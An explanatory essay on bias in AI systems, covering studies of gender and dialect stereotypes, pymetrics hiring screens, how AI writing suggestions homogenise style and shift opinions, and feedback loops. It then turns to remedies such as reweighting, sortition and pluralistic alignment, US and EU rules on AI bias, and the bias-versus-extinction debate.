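Training against prejudice can also overcorrect. Fulgu and Capraro gave three OpenAI models sentences in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about loving football, and asked them to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Of the 20 pairs of sentences, 17 relied on stereotypes and three stated the writer's gender. They ran each sentence ten times. Their index is 0 if a model always gives the stereotypical gender and 1 if it always gives the opposite.

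| Model | Sentences typical of girls | Sentences typical of boys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models often described a girl who liked football but rarely a boy who liked ballet. An index above zero isn't necessarily an error, since plenty of girls play football. The asymmetry is harder to defend, although it was smaller in the later models.

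Direct questions can also miss prejudice against men. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it is acceptable to harass somebody to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It answered 1 all 50 times when the victim was a woman, but averaged 3.34 when the victim was a man. The gap was similar for abuse but almost disappeared for torture, which is less central to debates about women's rights. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank moral violations directly, they found no such bias.

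Fulgu and Capraro attribute the pattern to post-training, but they had no earlier versions of the models to compare. Repeating one sentence 50 times measures how consistently a model answers it, but doesn't test whether the result holds for other wordings.

The reversal is not a general preference for women, since models preferred men's names in the résumé test and male animals in the stories. Finkley and colleagues cite a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some stereotypically male fields, but also in stereotypically female ones. They also cite work by Mickel and colleagues in which models mentioned women more often but still described them differently from men. This pattern may be uneven because developers correct the cases they think to check, such as women in male-dominated jobs, and few would think to check animal stories.

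### Views about a group and views from it

The surveys discussed earlier, such as OpinionQA, compare a model's opinions with a group's own, whereas matched-pair tests can show how a model judges the group. In the dialect study, the models repeated what other people have said about a group, whose members would presumably not call themselves "lazy" and "ignorant".

A model could therefore match Black Americans' survey answers perfectly and still link their dialect with worse jobs. Adding more text by Black writers to the training data might improve the match without weakening that link, if pages that mock the dialect stay in the data.

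### From the laboratory to a hiring decision

A gap in a test matters most if it also appears in decisions about real people. Hiring offers unusually good evidence because *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from about 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a program on the games of at least 50 of the employer's current staff and those of other people, and the program recommended applicants who played like the staff. The programs did not use names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one.

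American regulators use the *four-fifths rule* as a warning sign of discrimination. It applies when a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics passed. It recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But an overall ratio can hide large differences between jobs, as in this invented example with equal numbers of applicants for each job:

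| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Second | 50% | 56% | 1.12 |
| Both together | 55% | 49% | 0.89 |

Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately and found that 10.6 per cent of the jobs with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. These jobs received about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed the screening. For Asian applicants, the figure was 29,320.

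A name-swap test would have found nothing wrong with pymetrics, because its programs never saw a name. Matched-pair tests can therefore miss unequal outcomes that arise from other information, in this case how people played games. They can also exaggerate the effect of wording, because a model given only a tweet has nothing else to judge by, whereas a real application includes qualifications that may matter more.

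The pymetrics figures can't confirm that dialect prejudice affects hiring, because the programs were not chatbots. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. They also didn't know what employers finally decided, although they think applicants without a recommendation were very likely rejected. Failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself make a practice illegal.

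People who review a biased AI recommendation do not necessarily correct it. The University of Washington (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with and without suggestions from simulated AI systems. Their choices showed little racial bias when they had no suggestions, but mirrored the AI's bias when they did.

When many employers use the same supplier, an applicant can also face the same disadvantage repeatedly. Someone who applied to several employers using pymetrics could be judged on the same games each time. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent were not recommended for any, more than expected if the decisions had been independent.

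## How skewed answers affect the people who use them

The applicants in the hiring data could not choose which program judged them. People who write with a language model can ignore its suggestions, but in experiments their style and opinions still shifted toward the model's. Their writing may later become training data for other models. People may also stop using a system that serves them badly, and so stop supplying it with data.

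### Writing style

Autocomplete suggests words that its model rates as likely to come next. A woman who types "I think Mum should" in a message to her brother might see "look at care homes", and accepting it with one key is quicker than typing what she had in mind. The suggestion also appears before she has finished her sentence, which favours common phrases over unusual ones.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this on 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Nobody had prompted the model to write like an American, but its first suggestion to Indian participants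 was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts from the same country were also more alike with AI.

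The similarity between the Indians' and Americans' texts rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians used AI and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. So the Indians' writing seems to have moved further towards the Americans' than the Americans' did towards theirs, though both effects are small.

A classifier's accuracy at telling the two nationalities apart also fell, from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent. On the emails alone it fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, when always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55. An email requesting leave is unlikely to mention a national dish or festival, so the change was probably in the phrasing. Corrected grammar doesn't explain it, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

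Some of what was lost was specific detail. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while a text written with AI mentioned gifts, happiness and warmth. Another participant, writing without AI, described Malabar-style biryani with lemon pickle and date chutney, while a text written with AI mentioned "rich flavors and spices". These are selected examples by different people, but they show how a text can become vaguer without containing anything false.

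Participants accepted only 12.3 per cent of the suggestions they saw, and no Indian participant wrote about the first public figure the tool proposed. Sushi appeared in three Indian texts written with AI and in none written without it. With AI, 44 per cent of Indians chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54 per cent without it. These numbers are too small to show that anyone's tastes changed. But because the tool made a suggestion at almost every pause, its words still made up 53 per cent of the average Indian text and 42 per cent of the average American one.

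The tool also cut the average time per task by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans, though the Indians gained less from each suggestion they accepted. Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians had to edit suggestions more often, in 63.5 per cent of tasks compared with 59.4 per cent for Americans. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the test counted repeated resamples of the same tasks as new evidence. The similarity results are also less certain than they look, since the researchers treated 6,960 pairs of texts by 118 people as independent. Everyone wrote in a single sitting, so the experiment can't show whether people who use such a tool every day absorb more of its style or learn to ignore it.

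### Opinions

A suggestion can also supply an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3. Hidden instructions steered it towards praising social media for one group and criticising it for the other.

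Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in a given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 35 per cent of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured it. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. A shift of 0.22 is small for any one person. Someone picked at random from the favourable group would hold a more positive view than someone picked from the group that wrote alone about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the assistant had no effect.

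Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and a quarter of participants never accepted any. The effect on their writing was largest among those who finished quickly, but people who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards the assistant's side. Few noticed the slant. When the assistant argued against their own view, 30 per cent of participants said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10 per cent when it agreed with them.

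The result has since held up on more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not noticeably reduce the effect.

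The reason opinions shift is less clear. People sometimes infer what they believe from what they have just said or written. Jakesch and colleagues thought this might partly explain the shift, since the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions. But Particle.news reports that in the newer experiments, attitudes shifted even when participants did not accept the suggested text. Reading an argument while forming an opinion may be enough to influence that opinion.

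Neither study shows how long the change lasts. Jakesch and colleagues asked for opinions in the same session as the writing, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed participants after the task. A shift in opinion that fades the same day would matter much less than one that lasts until an election.

The assistants were also far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. In the 2023 experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the chosen side. A commercial model with a mild lean would presumably move each user less, but Mor Naaman, a co-author of both studies, worried in Science News that a popular model could push very many people the same way. That is an extrapolation from online experiments, and it leaves out the other influences on people's opinions, including arguments with friends who use a different model.

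An experiment with a simpler task shows how people can resist a biased system and still absorb some of its bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI program's answer and could change their own. They switched in only 33 per cent of the cases where the program disagreed with them, but their judgements still became more biased after working with it.

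### Who people imagine is speaking

How far users follow a suggestion may depend on how they picture its source. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) found in a set of studies that people tend to see AI as white even when it has no face, voice or name.

Dolan (2026), in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, describes the first two studies. In one, 459 American adults, split equally between White, Black, Asian and Hispanic participants, chose a racial or ethnic group for each of six technologies, including a chatbot, a robot and a self-driving car. They chose White 72 per cent of the time on average. In the other, 465 adults answered in their own words and named a race for 75 per cent of the technologies. Of those answers, 71 per cent were White, or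 about 53 per cent of all answers. The pattern was the same whatever the participant's own race, and studies in Japan and India found the same tendency.

Both questions asked about race, so they may have prompted people to think of one. In a further study with a "no race" button, the participants who did name a race were still more likely to pick White. The association may come partly from humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures and films, which mostly portray AI as white, as Cave and Dihal pointed out in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). Gamez-Djokic and Waytz add that people may be guessing at who programs AI, who uses it and whose knowledge went into its training data.

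The researchers then varied what they told participants about that data. When a system had supposedly learned from Black and Latino adults, participants gave it less intellectually demanding work than they gave an identical system that had supposedly learned from white adults or whose data the researchers left unspecified. If a company collected more data from neglected groups and advertised this, some customers might therefore think less of its product.

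People seem to recognize bias more readily from an AI system's performance than from its training data. In three experiments with 769 people, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* found that participants shown unrepresentative training pictures for a program that reads facial expressions mostly did not conclude that the program was biased. They did reach that conclusion when they saw it perform worse for one race. Users may therefore miss a skew until they see its effects, which are hard to notice when each user sees only their own answers.

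Both white participants and others also trusted AI recommendations more when they perceived the system as whiter, but this is a correlation from surveys and experiments. These studies did not test whether people follow a chatbot's advice about a family member more readily because they imagine a white adviser. Scientific American reported in 2026 that studies often conflict on whether people see even robots, which have bodies, as having a race.

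### When poorly served users leave

A user who gets poor answers can also give up on the system. If its developer retrains it on data from the remaining users, the next version will have fewer examples from people like her. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with a simple rule for each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

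Suppose a speech recogniser has 900 users with a common accent and 100 with a rare one, and gains 90 and 10 new users from these groups each round. The share of each group that leaves equals the system's error rate for that group, which starts at 10 per cent for the common accent and 30 per cent for the rare one. After one round, the rare-accent group has 100 × 0.7 + 10 = 80 users. The retrained system has fewer examples of their speech, so its error rate for them rises to 35 per cent, and after the second round 80 × 0.65 + 10 = 62 remain.

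| | Common accent | Rare accent | Rare accent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After round 1 | 900 | 80 | 8.2% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 62 | 6.4% |

If the error rate then stayed at 35 per cent, the group would keep shrinking until the number leaving matched the 10 who join. It would level off at about 29 users, or 3 per cent of the total, even though one in ten new users would still have the rare accent.

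A group can end up badly served even when the groups start out equal. If one group is best served by a prediction of −1 and an equally large group by 1, a prediction of 0 suits both equally. But if training minimises the absolute error, one extra user on either side moves the best prediction all the way to that side. The other group is then badly served, and more of its members leave. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups of the same size began with similar accuracy, but in most runs chance differences eventually shifted the model towards one group, and accuracy for the other fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

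The evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues paid workers to retype tweets in African American or standard American English using various autocomplete programs, and collected 1,000 answers on how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the program. From these answers, the researchers estimated that about 70 per cent of the African American English group would stay with an ordinarily trained program and 85 per cent with one trained to reduce its worst errors. So quality seems to affect whether people want to stay. But the workers only stated an intention, they were not required to speak the dialect they were typing, and the researchers simulated the later rounds because a live test would have cost too much.

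The loop also occurs only if users are free to leave and the developer relies on their data. An employee whose company has bought the tool may have to keep using it, and dissatisfied users who complain may supply more useful data than satisfied ones. Most of a chatbot's pretraining text comes from the web, so losing users would mainly affect the prompts and ratings that developers collect from them for post-training.

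### When models learn from other models' text

Rare views can disappear from training data even if nobody leaves. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and web crawlers also collect chatbot answers posted online. As the 90/10 example showed, a temperature below 1 makes a model's output more one-sided than the text it learned from. If the next model learns from that output, its own output will be even more one-sided.

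Suppose a tenth of human-written passages about an ageing mother favour the family home. Suppose also that every model learns the proportions in its training data exactly and generates text at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows what share of the passages on this topic in each model's training data favour the family home.

| Training data for | AI text only after the first model | Half AI text, half human text |
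|---|---|---|
| First model (human text) | 10% | 10% |
| Second model | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Third model | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| Fourth model | 1.4% | 7.0% |

In the first case, the view's share falls towards zero. In the second, it settles at just under 7 per cent because new human text keeps reintroducing the view.

Chance can remove a view even at a temperature of 1, where a model's output matches its data on average. If one passage in 1,000 expresses a view and a model writes 1,000 passages, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will contain it. If none do, a model trained only on those passages has no example of the view to learn from, so the view cannot return. If each new model learns from 1,000 passages by the last, the chance that the view has disappeared rises to 53 per cent after two rounds and 63 per cent after three. Real training sets are much larger, so this matters most for questions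 with little text about them, such as the customs of a small community.

These calculations use simplified models and don't show that current chatbots have lost any particular view. Developers can select the AI text they use, or ask a model to write from unusual standpoints. But keeping enough human text in the training data may be hard. GPT-4o supplied about half the words in the essays that Agarwal and colleagues collected from Indians writing with AI help, and a crawler that found those essays online would have no obvious way to detect that AI had written part of them.

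## Ways to change whose views a system reflects, and their limits

Developers can change whose views a model reflects by adjusting its training data, the error that training minimises, the feedback it receives or its written rules. Every such change requires deciding how much each group should count, and most require information about people that developers rarely have.

### Reweighting the data

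The simplest remedy is to add examples from a neglected group, as the face-analysis companies did. A developer who can't get more examples can *reweight* the existing ones by multiplying each example's loss by a number:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the data

Suppose people over 65 are 20 per cent of the population but supplied only 50 of 1,000 judgements about where ageing parents should live. Each of their judgements gets a weight of 4, and each of the other 950 gets about 0.84, so older people have 20 per cent of the total influence.

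Reweighting reduces precision, because 50 judgements now stand in for 200 and any unusual ones among them count four times. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 679, so about a third of the data's precision is lost. Reweighting also can't supply a view that none of the 50 judgements expresses.

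Both remedies require developers to know which group each example came from, and they seldom know this for web text. They can instead favor a language or a website, but the pages given more weight may come from people outside the group or from a content farm.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the goal of training. *Worst-group training* ignores the average loss and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

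choose the model with the lowest value of max(loss for group A, loss for group B, …)

One way to change whose views a system reflects is to train it in rounds, each time giving more weight to the group with the highest loss in the previous round. The weights then depend on the model's errors, whereas ordinary reweighting takes them from a census.

In the earlier 90/10 example, the right answer was 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, and the model couldn't tell the two groups apart. With squared error, the best prediction equals the minority's weight.

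| Minority's weight | Prediction | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ordinary training) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 50% (worst-group training) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Worst-group training stops at 0.5, because any further shift would make the majority the worst-served group. By then the average error has nearly tripled. The prediction would be the same if the minority were 1 per cent of the population, since the formula doesn't include group sizes. Using it is therefore a choice to weight groups equally, which can give each member of a smaller group more weight than each member of a larger one.

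The trade-off between groups is usually smaller when the input shows who belongs to which group. But if one group's error can't fall below 30 per cent because its outcomes are hard to predict, reducing another group's error from 20 to 10 per cent does not improve the worst-group training objective. Hashimoto and colleagues' version needs no group labels because it concentrates on the examples with the highest losses, whoever they come from. But some of those examples may have high losses only because their outcomes were mislabelled.

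### Giving annotators a real choice

A more representative panel of annotators achieves little if all the answers they compare express the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They prepared three answers to each of 60 everyday requests, one balanced and two from opposite ends of a scale of values. Most of the scales ran from traditional to secular values or from "survival" (emphasizing economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (emphasizing individual autonomy). About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between these answers and a standard one from a Llama model.

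People's preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expression sides of the two scales. Only 41 per cent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

Annotators usually see at most four answers to a prompt. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time. If all prompts were alike, about 4 per cent of single answers would be traditional, and a developer would need about 23 answers for a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one traditional answer. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily make the values more varied.

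The researchers found that a much cheaper solution was to ask one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then used an AI judge to pick the answers closest to a chosen value and trained models on its choices. Models trained on independently written answers beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the varied answers won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Varied answers from one model worked much better than independent answers from 21 models. The same AI judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows what a model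 can learn from such data but not whether people would like the outcome.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta released in July 2025. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, two-thirds of them not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see disagreements that they would miss with one annotator per prompt. The data includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but these don't account for differences in education and religion. The five countries are also a small part of a chatbot's market.

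### Choosing annotators by lot

*Sortition* is the selection of people by lot, as for a citizens' assembly. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied it to 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset. A program searched for panels of 145 that matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. It then set the odds of a lottery among those panels so that the person least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible.

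The researchers trained one model only on the choices of a panel drawn from this lottery. They trained another on everyone's choices, weighted by each person's chance of selection:

loss = sum of (chance of selection × person's average loss) ÷ sum of chances of selection

Using each person's average loss stops people who made many comparisons from dominating. The researchers tested the models using 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had written in an earlier exercise. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the principles and ranked the models' answers.

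| Comparison | How often the first model won |
|---|---|
| Panel only, against all raters unweighted | 61.8% |
| Panel only, against PRISM's own American sample | 57.6% |
| All raters weighted, against all raters unweighted | 52.0% |

The panel had an advantage despite supplying only a tenth as many comparisons as the full group, but representativeness alone may not explain it. Averaged over many draws, training on a panel has the same objective as training with the weights, yet the panel helped far more. The main experiment used a single panel, which could have been a lucky draw. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, although the quotas were American. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right number of Catholics and the right number of people over 65 but no Catholics over 65.

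### Giving the same answer whoever is asking

Other methods try to stop a model from treating users differently when their race or gender is irrelevant. Demir and colleagues' prompt-swap test showed that reward models favoured answers tailored to a group, and they trained models in four ways to counter this. Their results show how hard it is to define "the same answer".

The most direct method pushed the model to give every next word the same probability for a man as for a woman. This worked well on multiple-choice tests. But in longer answers, the model inserted short demographic phrases, and answers that began alike later diverged.

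Another method scored each answer under both versions of the prompt and used the average. An answer that scores 10 and 2 then beats one that scores 5 and 5, so training can still reward unequal treatment. A third method tried to equalise the average scores of the answers to the two prompts, but a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't on the same scale.

The most successful method compares the answers written for a man and a woman under the same prompt. The program takes the man's answers, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. Training then reduces the gap between the two average scores, and does the same in the other direction. AI judges rated this method highest for even-handedness, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness from ordinary feedback training. Like the other methods, it only slowed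 the growth of bias.

Identical treatment isn't always right, either. Of the 2,582 pairs of prompts in the dataset, 379 called for different answers, for example because a health risk differs between women and men. For another 466, either approach was reasonable. Sorting the pairs takes judgment, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute the results. The method also doesn't change the model's outlook, so a chatbot that gave every user a young graduate's advice about ageing mothers would still pass the test.

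### Asking the public for rules

Developers can instead ask the public to write the principles a model follows. The 75 principles in the sortition study came from an exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. According to Sana and colleagues, about 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant cast fewer than 40 votes, and so judged only a small part of the list.

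The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. Anthropic trained an experimental model on them but kept control of its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Most participants agreed with most of it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others. In Coyne's terms, both companies treated the public as a source of evidence about what people think, but did not give it authority to decide.

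### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap describes three forms of *pluralistic alignment*, the design of AI for people whose values differ.

| Form | Reply to the question about the mother |
|---|---|
| Presenting several views ("Overton" pluralism) | Explains the case for the family home and the case for a care home |
| Adapting to a user ("steerable" pluralism) | Recommends whichever option fits the values the user has expressed |
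| Matching a population ("distributional" pluralism) | Recommends the family home in 60 per cent of replies if 60 per cent of people would |

Presenting several views leaves the decision to the user, but someone must still decide which views are reasonable enough to include. The reply is also longer, and warmer wording for one option can still steer the user towards it. If a model instead gave each answer as often as people in a population hold that view, two people who asked the same question could get opposite recommendations by chance.

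Adapting to each user seems to avoid both problems, but the model needs information about the user and may fill any gaps with a stereotype. It may also reinforce the user's false beliefs. Demir and colleagues cite research in which reward models gave higher scores to answers that matched a user's stated views. If a woman believes a herbal supplement is curing her mother's dementia, a model trained to adapt to her might support that belief along with her views on family duty. Developers could limit adaptation to questions of value, but the decision about the mother's care depends on both values and facts.

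### When no answer can satisfy everyone

If 60 per cent of people want the model to recommend the family home and 40 per cent a care home, any single recommendation disappoints a large group. With three options, there may not even be a majority favourite. Suppose annotators form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Family home | Care home | Live-in carer |
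| B | Care home | Live-in carer | Family home |
| C | Live-in carer | Family home | Care home |

Even with a perfectly representative panel, a majority may prefer some alternative to whatever the model recommends. This happens if two-thirds prefer the family home to a care home, two-thirds prefer a care home to a live-in carer, and two-thirds prefer a live-in carer to the family home. A Bradley-Terry reward model would give all three answers the same score, because each wins as often as it loses. Feedback training would then not change how often the model gives each answer, so those proportions would still reflect the web text it was trained on.

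### The American definition of an unbiased model

Governments have begun to define unbiased AI themselves. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry it out. These models must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and must show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

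The word "intentionally" matters because much of the skew described so far is unintended. A developer who hires mostly young annotators and ends up with a liberal model has arguably not encoded a judgement intentionally, though the model may still fail the broader requirement of neutrality.

Vought presents the order as a way to get reliable answers free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The order's defenders can point to a real problem, since there is evidence that most chatbots lean left of centre. The requirement to disclose built-in judgements is also easier to apply than a requirement to be neutral, which would need an agreed midpoint.

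A coalition of government contractors objected that companies supplying someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, then weakened its standard contract clause. The final version drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But it lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley).

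Two critics quoted in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) were relieved but still wary. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but warned that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording still left some room for political pressure on vendors, but less than before.

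The GSA's softer clause didn't repeal the order. On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates for the two principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory. Vought's instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

Some agencies also use an older meaning of bias. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines algorithmic bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes, requires vendors to test for it, and lists the order's two principles separately. Vendors must therefore meet both sets of requirements, and a model could easily meet only one. For example, it might treat both political parties alike but misunderstand Black speakers more often than white ones.

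### The European rules on biased data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It would not normally cover a chatbot's advice about an ageing mother. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must also look for and take steps to prevent biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

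| | American order | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Language models that federal agencies buy | High-risk AI systems, public or private |
| Main test | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers | Representative data and action against harmful bias |
| Position in December 2026 | In force through purchasing rules | Not yet applicable |

The European approach requires data to be "sufficiently" representative of the people the system will affect, which is a better definition of representativeness than most. It also requires providers to look for discrimination, since balanced data is not enough. But "sufficiently" is vague because the rules set no number, and a provider could meet the data requirements while post-training still skews the results.

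These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay removes a safeguard for people whom a biased hiring program rejects in the meantime, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

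European privacy law restricts the use of data on religion and ethnicity, which developers need to compare results across these groups. This hinders nearly every remedy above. The law that postponed the duties also added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must secure the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

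Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the permission now extends to all AI systems and models. The European Commission wanted to allow this whenever it was necessary, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on "strict necessity". A looser test would make it easier to find groups that a system serves badly, but the stricter test limits how many companies hold records of people's religion or ethnicity, which someone could steal or use to discriminate against them.

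## The argument that bias is a more urgent problem than extinction

Since at least 2016, some critics have argued that concern about human extinction attracts too much of the money and political attention that work against bias needs. Their claim is about priorities, so it could be wrong even if everything they say about biased systems is true.

### From Crawford's article to the open letters

Kate Crawford made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article from June 2016. She wrote that warnings about existential risk from people such as Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, but called this worry "a distraction" from the racism and sexism already present in algorithms. Her examples included Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. She called such errors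 "fundamentally a data problem".

A more serious example was software that American judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software was twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants. It was also twice as likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk. Crawford acknowledged that nobody outside the company that made it knew why, because the formulas were secret. The case therefore shows unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that skewed data was the cause.

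That October, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo developed the argument in *Nature*. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as saying that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Hospitals and courts were using AI, yet researchers had no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. Crawford and Calo proposed a *social-systems analysis* to examine how a system affects everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation.

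A program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications recommended that doctors send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who had needed further care. Asking how the hospital worked would reveal this problem, which someone looking only at the data might miss.

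Crawford and Calo objected that superintelligence scenarios dominated public debate, but they still counted thought experiments, including those about superintelligence, among three valuable ways of studying AI's effects.

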